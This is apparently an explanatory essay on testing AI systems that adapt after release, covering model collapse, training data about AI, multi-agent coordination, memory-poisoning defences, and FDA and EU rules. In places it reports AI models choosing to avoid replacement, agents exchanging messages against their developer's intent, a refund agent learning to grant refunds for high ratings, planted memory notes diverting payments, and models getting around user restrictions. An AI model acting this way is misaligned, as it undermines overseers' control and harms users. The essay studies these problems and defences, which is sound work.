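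Herbert Simon made a similar argument the same year about opinion polls and elections. The proof shows only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera notes that to find it, the forecaster must know R, including how far suppliers will believe her, and she may never learn that. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

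Perdomo and colleagues' result partly answers the objection about knowledge. In the one-number example, where R(P) = 10 + 0.5P, the stable prediction of 20 is a correct public forecast because R(20) = 20. A forecaster who knows nothing about R can reach it by repeatedly publishing a forecast, measuring the outcome and publishing an updated forecast, as long as people don't react too strongly or change how they react.

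The same reasoning applies to a published safety test. If a tester announces that the airline's chatbot will waive 13.5 per cent of fees, more customers may ask for a waiver, and the figure will then be too low. Some higher figure could be correct even after everyone has read it. But the tester can't work out that figure from the snapshot alone, because the snapshot contains nothing about how customers respond to reports.

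### Models trained on other models' output

A slower feedback loop comes from the text that developers collect for training. Some of the web now consists of older models' output, and a model trained on it may inherit their mistakes and make them worse. Researchers call the worst form of this problem "model collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which models lose rare cases, from a late stage, in which their output no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

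Even a very simple model can show the effect. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and estimates the average and the variance (the average squared distance from the average). They then draw 100 imaginary heights using those two numbers, estimate both again from these heights, and repeat. The usual estimate of the variance from 100 heights is too small by 1 per cent on average. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of its original value, and very tall and very short people have nearly vanished from the samples.

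Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of discarding the original data at each generation. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on a collection of simple children's stories. Each new model was trained from scratch on stories written by the previous one. In one version of the experiment the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other the researchers kept both.

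When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on unseen stories rose with each generation. By the eighth generation, one model wrote of "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally many purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. Models that generate molecules gave similar results. Models that generate faces still got worse when data accumulated, but much more slowly, and their images lost details such as glasses.

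A simplified version with linear models shows why accumulating data helps. Suppose the first generation contributes an error of 1. If new data replace old, each generation adds another 1, so the error after 100 generations is 100. If data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the data and adds at most 1/i² to the error. The total is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 for any number of generations.

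Papers disagree about whether keeping real data in the training mix prevents model collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that it generally doesn't unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero, and finds that bigger models can suffer more. *Position* (2025) replies that conditions of this kind are sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that accumulating data can work for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others still collapse severely.

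Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error across a series of models stays below some limit. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on a mix of real and synthetic data with one trained on the same amount of real data, and finds that the mixed one does worse. Both results can be true, since an error can level off and still be higher than it would have been with real data alone. A developer who keeps the original data probably needn't fear that models will become useless, but the synthetic text may still lower their quality.

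### Models that read about AI

People also write about AI, and later models learn from that writing. If most of it describes machines that lie and seek power, a model trained to continue text may continue "You are an AI assistant" with text about an assistant that does the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch, with the same design but different training text about AI.

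For the "filtered" version, the researchers removed most text about AI and about menacing non-human characters such as HAL 9000. For two other versions, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems in risky situations behaved badly for one version and well for the other. Each version then answered thousands of questions with one acceptable and one harmful option, such as letting its developers replace it or avoiding replacement. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices.

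| Training text | Questions drawn from articles | Questions drawn from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The invented documents described situations like those in the article questions, and none were written for the textbook questions. The good examples therefore taught the model something general, while the bad examples affected it only in the situations they described.

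The second stage of training teaches a model to be helpful and safe. After this stage, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, which Tice and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has already been trained on plenty of text about it.

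These results mean that the world's reaction to one model could change how later models behave. For example, a tester could publish an account of a model that deceived its developers, newspapers could repeat it, and the next model could be trained on the coverage. But the evidence that warnings about AI make later models worse is weak. Training on billions of tokens of bad examples raised harmful choices by only six points, and the increase disappeared after further training. The filter had a larger effect, but it removed so many kinds of text that it is unclear which kind mattered. The models are also small by current standards, each version was trained only once, and choosing between two answers is very different from acting.

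A developer could try to catch such effects by examining the data before training on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI system read a dataset and estimate how likely training on it was to cause each kind of misbehaviour. They found that many failures were predictable this way, but the forecasts were not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of data. Their work covers the narrower training that follows the first stage, so it doesn't show that anyone could forecast the effect of a year of news about AI.

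### Many copies at once

Other copies of a model, as well as people, increasingly respond to its output. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a July 2026 test in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that the agents assigned one another tasks and reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

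When copies of a model communicate, a discovery by one becomes an input to all. Suppose a copy working alone has one chance in 1,000 of finding an undesirable shortcut. A tester who runs copies separately will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent. If 1,200 copies can share what they find, the chance that at least one finds the shortcut is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.999^1200), and every other copy may then use it. The weights and each copy's own chance of finding the shortcut are the same in both cases.

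Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand copies with similar instructions may all misread an ambiguous headline in the same direction and sell the same share, whereas a thousand human investors will disagree about it, and many of their errors will cancel out. This is why having one copy check another's work can make that work seem better than it is, as happened when GPT-3.5 marked essays written by GPT-3.5.

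Testers could run many copies of a snapshot together in a simulated environment and measure how the group behaves. They would have to decide how many copies to include, what each would work on and how they could communicate. In METR's case, the developer had not intended the copies to communicate.

### Frozen weights as Lucas's constants

Lucas proposed that economists forecast systems that react by finding parameters that stay constant when policy changes, and working out from them how people will behave under a new policy. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) calls these "deep parameters", such as people's preferences and the technology available to firms. DSGE models are economic models built on this idea. If a model's deep parameters are right, an economist can put a new policy into it and get a correct forecast.

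Frozen weights look like an ideal deep parameter, since a developer knows θ exactly and can keep it constant. The share of fees that the airline's chatbot waives, 13.5 per cent, is like the slope of the Phillips curve, because it depends on what customers happen to know. The rates of 80 per cent for messages that mention an illness and 10 per cent for other messages come from the network's response to each kind. If the tester measures these rates before release and is told that 60 per cent of customers will mention an illness, she can forecast that the chatbot will waive 52 per cent of fees.

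Lucas's method relies on constants for everyone whose reactions matter, and the weights cover only the chatbot. The airline has no record of its customers' preferences, their forums or how they learn. To forecast the rate in use, a forecaster has to know how customers react (h) as well as how the chatbot behaves (f), and economists have always found h difficult.

The 80 per cent rate isn't constant either. She measured it on messages customers wrote before they knew that illness mattered. Once they know, they may write longer and sadder messages, which could raise the rate to 95 per cent without any change in θ. The function as a whole is constant, but she can learn how it responds to a new kind of message only by running it.

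Economists who use language models in their own research have met the same difficulty. Some have a model label thousands of news reports or political texts, then use the labels to estimate how one thing affects another. *Large Language Models* (2024) shows that seemingly minor choices of model and prompt can change the size of the estimate and even its sign, and that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a model will do on a new task. It recommends having people label a small sample of the texts, measuring the model's errors on that sample and correcting the estimate.

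The airline could do the same by checking a few hundred recent conversations each month. Those conversations would reflect how customers had already reacted, so the airline would have seen the effect of the forum post only after the post had begun to cost it money.

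## Can tests of one fixed version cover a system that adapts?

An airline that checks its chatbot's conversations every month finds a problem only after customers have run into it. Tests before release can find problems sooner, but each one measures a single version under conditions the tester chose. Researchers disagree about how much such tests can show if they examine only the model.

### Is safety a property of the model?

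Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email may warn of a deadline and ask the reader to open a link, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could be sure of refusing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most questions that someone making a biological weapon would ask are general questions about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as the scanners that email services already run, placed where attackers use the output.

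They would still use model testing for early warning of what attackers can do, and they accept that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, in any context. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. He wrote that deciding which goes where takes skill and care, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other don't help. Models whose weights anyone can download illustrate his point. Users can run them without the developer's filters or monitoring, so trained refusals are among the few protections that come with these models, though further training can remove the refusals.

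The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Their phishing argument also depends on the model lacking information about the scheme, and that is changing. An agent that writes the email, builds the web page and records who clicked has information about most of the scheme, so it makes more sense to train that agent to refuse than to train a chatbot to do so. But the agent gets this information from its tools and memory, so a tester has to include them to find out whether it refuses.

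### The same weights with different instructions

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, extend the argument from misuse to how a system treats its ordinary users. They write a deployed system's behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the weights, which we have written as θ so far. S is the scaffolding, which includes the instructions, memory, search, tools and interface. C is the setting, meaning the users, the task and whoever oversees the system.

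Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other has the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The two systems behave differently despite having identical weights, so testing the model alone cannot distinguish them. This follows from logic, but it is harder to say how much the scaffolding around a model matters in practice, and whether existing tests would reveal its effects.

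For the second question, the Oxford team had two trained coders score 16 well-known benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight properties, such as whether the benchmark tests if a model asks for missing information. None of the 16 tested whether a model helps users check its answers. Only one addressed whether users can steer how the model works, and it did so indirectly. The audit doesn't show that these omissions matter.

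To address that, the team gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which made 180 conversations. Two people who did not know which instructions a model had received then rated the conversations. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer, across the 12 questions that left out information the model needed.

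| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask clarifying questions first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's scores to the maximum on all 12 questions but did not improve GPT-4o's scores. Llama did best with no special instructions, though the differences between its scores could be due to chance. A company therefore can't test a set of instructions on one model and assume it will work on another.

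Each average rests on only 12 conversations, and the raters judged whether an answer contained aids to checking, not whether anybody used them. The experiment also casts doubt on the paper's proposal that a test at a lower level, such as answers under one fixed set of instructions, gives only an upper bound on how well the deployed system will do. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with the right instructions, so the plain score was not an upper bound. OpenAI's models likewise respected warnings more often in real programming work than in a test, so tests can underestimate a deployed system as well as overestimate it.

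Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that only model-level tests are cheap and comparable between laboratories. They reply that testers could agree on a few fixed sets of scaffolding and run every model with each. They also respond to the objection that companies already measure their products in use, arguing that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company's goals, not whether its users can spot a wrong answer. They want anyone who calls a model aligned to say which combinations of M, S and C the evidence covers.

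Their experiment was a laboratory test of fixed models, and it worked because the researchers could change the instructions while keeping the weights fixed. It is therefore a reason to test more configurations rather than to give up on testing. But the experiment held S fixed within each run. In a system with persistent memory, S changes every day, and the tested configuration may not exist a month later.

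### Holding a system still

Developers have at least five ways to try to keep a deployed system close to the version they tested, but none affects every kind of adaptation.

| Measure | Adaptation it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pin a snapshot | Further training | Users miss improvements and fixes |
| Restrict memory | Learning between sessions | The system stops learning, or learns less |
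| Reset the session or memory | Drift in a long session, or build-up of notes | The system loses useful lessons along with bad ones |
| Release in stages | None directly, but fewer people meet a bad update | Most users wait for the new version |
| Keep testing after release | None directly, but the developer learns of a change | Money, and access to users' data |

Pinning a snapshot does not address the other rows, and unannounced server changes can still alter the answers. Providers also eventually retire old snapshots, so a customer can postpone an update but not always avoid it.

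A developer can let an agent learn under supervision and then make its notes read-only. The notes are then as fixed as the weights, so a tester can examine the two together. The agent may keep much of the benefit of memory, since Mistral Large did better at the banking tasks with another model's finished notes than with notes it was still writing. But the notes won't reflect later changes, such as a new refund policy, until someone edits them.

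Resets also make testing easier by limiting how long a system can keep changing. Suppose the owner clears an agent's memory after every 50 customers. A tester can then simulate the whole period between resets. If she runs 300 such simulations and sees no serious failure, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of periods will contain one, as long as her simulated customers resemble the real ones. Without resets, the simulation has no natural stopping point. The refund-granting agent learned its bad lesson between its 50th and 60th rounds, so a 50-round test would have missed it, but clearing the agent's memory at round 50 would have kept it from learning that lesson in that run.

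A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and an update introduces a fault that affects one in 10,000. If 1 per cent of users get the update, the fault will appear in about three conversations over three days, compared with 300 if everyone had it. There is a 95 per cent chance of at least one case in that time, though somebody still has to recognise it.

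Staged release works less well for problems that depend on scale. Few people will post tips on a forum about a chatbot that hardly anyone can use, and fewer sessions will read a note in a shared memory. A version could therefore look safe with 1 per cent of users and behave differently with 100 per cent, even with the same weights and instructions.

Repeated tests catch changes only in the parts of the system they include. A fixed set of questions, run every day against an empty memory, can reveal a change in the weights or servers but not in what the agent has learned. To detect changes in what it has learned, the tester needs a copy of the live memory, which may contain a lot of customers' personal information.

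### Guarding the notes

Two proposals from 2026 try to make changes to an agent's memory safer while still allowing them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a three-part layer of software between an agent and its notes, called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM).

1. A write gate compares each new note with a protected set of core facts and rejects the note if it contradicts them.
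2. A read gate removes notes that the current user has no right to see, and notes that have gone stale. It scores freshness as exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the note and η and κ set how fast the score falls. With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a cut-off of 0.2, a note expires after 48 days without use.
3. From time to time, the software corrects the notes against a permanent log of what actually happened.

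The log is meant to keep the agent's records from gradually becoming distorted. In the paper's example, an agent records that a user likes mildly spicy food, rewrites this as "likes spicy food" and later as "loves very spicy food", and then recommends ghost pepper wings.

Lam and colleagues measure the distance between the notes and the truth on a scale where 0 means they match in meaning. If each rewrite adds at most ε, T rewrites add at most T × ε. If the software corrects the notes after every N rewrites, the distance stays below about N × ε plus any error the correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.001, a thousand rewrites could add as much as 1.0 to the distance, but correcting the notes every 50 rewrites keeps it below about 0.05 plus that leftover error.

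The proof assumes that each correction brings the notes back to within a fixed distance of the truth, which would be hard to achieve. SSGM is a design, not a working program, and the paper reports no experiments. It sets out three hypotheses for others to test, including that drift levels off in tasks longer than 100 turns. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that checking every note would slow an agent down and that a strict gate might reject a true change, such as a customer's new address.

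SSGM might not have stopped the refund agent either. The agent's note that refunds earn high ratings was accurate and would have matched the log. It need not have contradicted any core fact, and the agent would have used it too often for it to go stale. SSGM protects against notes that are false, forbidden or out of date, but some of the worst behaviour in the memory experiments came from notes that were none of these.

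*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) judges a note by what it makes the agent do. In one example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five notes. The most suspicious-looking note is harmless, while a routine-looking one makes the agent send the payment to an attacker.

To find such notes, the researchers save the agent's state just before an action and let it continue. They then restore the state, have a language model remove anything suspect from one note, and let the agent continue again. They record whether the next action changed, whether an attack stopped working, whether a policy breach disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded. They do this three times for each note and take the majority result. A frozen model makes this kind of controlled rerun possible.

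Rerunning everything is too slow while a customer waits, so the researchers trained a small model to predict the four results from what the agent knows before it acts. When the predicted risk is above a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the note. The predictions were much worse without the record of what the agent had done so far. On one benchmark, a detection score with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The danger of a note therefore depends partly on when the agent reads it, which is another reason an owner can't find harmful notes just by reading them.

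In one set of tasks, attackers planted notes that stayed dormant until a sensitive subject came up. These attacks succeeded 77 per cent of the time without a defence and 3 per cent with DriftGuard, which also raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 12 to 56 per cent. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6 to 17 seconds for the three rival defences.

Detecting harmful notes was harder on a benchmark where only about 4 per cent of the retrieved notes were harmful. A detector set to flag 10 per cent of the harmless notes caught 55 per cent of the harmful ones, which means 23 correct flags and about 96 false ones in 1,000 notes. Rewriting a harmless note may do little damage, but when the researchers lowered the threshold so far that the system rewrote nearly everything, the agents completed far fewer tasks.

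Pan, Chen and colleagues use "memory drift" to mean that a planted or misleading note diverts an agent. All their attacks were deliberate, so the results don't cover habits that an agent slowly develops from dealing with honest customers. The method also examines one note at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss notes that do harm only in combination.

### Medical devices that change

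The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can go on sale, has had to work out how much a device can change before it needs another review. In an April 2019 paper, it distinguished locked algorithms, which give the same result every time they receive the same input and do not change with use, from adaptive algorithms, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process.

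A frozen language model fits neither definition well, because its answers vary even though its weights are fixed, and adding memory would make the deployed system adaptive.

Locking an algorithm doesn't make it safe. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts that the tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could appear accurate by agreeing with doctors who already suspected an infection.

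The FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan for devices that will change. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe three things in advance.

- The changes it plans to make.
- The methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them.
- The effects it expects the changes to have.

The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

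Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92 per cent of the collapsed lungs in a set of images that the engineers never use for training. If a new version fell short, the company would have to keep the old one. The assessment of effects might include the risk that extra images of adults could make the software worse on children. If the company wanted the software to find pneumonia as well, it would have to apply again.

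In effect, the FDA approves a procedure for changing the device as well as the device itself. This is close to testing how a model is updated instead of testing each version from scratch. But even a good pass mark becomes less reliable as the company tests more versions. If a version that is slightly too weak has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. A careful plan would limit how often the company can reuse the same test images.

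The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, thought the most noteworthy change from the draft was the title, which was broadened from machine learning to AI in general. The current version, from August 2025, includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Such guidance sets out the agency's thinking and is not legally enforceable.

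These plans suit manufacturers that control their own models. A company that builds a device on another firm's language model can't describe in advance what that firm will change. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such devices may change when their underlying model, prompts, way of searching for information or safeguards are changed. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that monitoring after release may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

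The discussion paper accepts that nobody can test every input. It suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, first with benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour, then with evidence from realistic clinical use. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without its output affecting patients. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards.

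The comparison with doctors has some merit, because a medical licence covers a person who will go on learning. But when a supplier changes the model in a device, the effect can be like a different doctor taking over under the same name without the hospital's knowledge.

None of this is policy yet. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper does not commit the FDA to anything. The FDA plans to issue guidance on AI, among other subjects, in its 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

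### The European rules

The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers both frozen and learning systems, because Article 3 defines an AI system as one that may, but need not, adapt after deployment. The same article defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

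Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. This closely resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the FDA reviews each plan, whereas the providers of many high-risk systems in Europe carry out the assessment themselves.

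Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a screening program has frozen weights but keeps notes on which past applicants did well, and its own choices determined who got the chance. The program would seem to count as a system that continues to learn, because its memory grows and the Act regulates systems rather than weights.

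A screening program with no memory can also be part of a feedback loop if applicants learn what it favours, as the airline's customers did. The rule on such loops covers only systems that continue to learn, so it does not clearly apply here. The provider would have to rely on the Act's more general requirements for accuracy and monitoring after release.

### What makes AI companies test again

AI developers have written their own rules about when to repeat safety tests, and the early rules depended mostly on training. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's first framework from 2023, reports that OpenAI committed to new evaluations at every doubling of computing power and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. Adding persistent memory or a web browser to a released model uses little or no extra training compute, so a rule based only on compute would not require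 a new test.

Later versions covered more of what happens after release. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also called for a new assessment when enough fine-tuning and other improvements, measured in calendar time, had accumulated since the last one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework included significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding major features, if they meant the earlier safety report no longer reasonably applied. This rule could cover memory and tools, but OpenAI decides whether the old report still applies. Changes that look minor individually may not prompt a new report, even if together they alter behaviour a good deal, as OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o did in April 2025.

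A system can also change within a single long session, which none of these triggers addresses. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained a long-running model specifically to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run, not just the latest action, for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who can let the run continue if the alarm was false. Before redeploying the model, the company evaluated the monitor by replaying a small set of internal runs. Like replayed conversations, these runs can't contain kinds of failure that have never happened.
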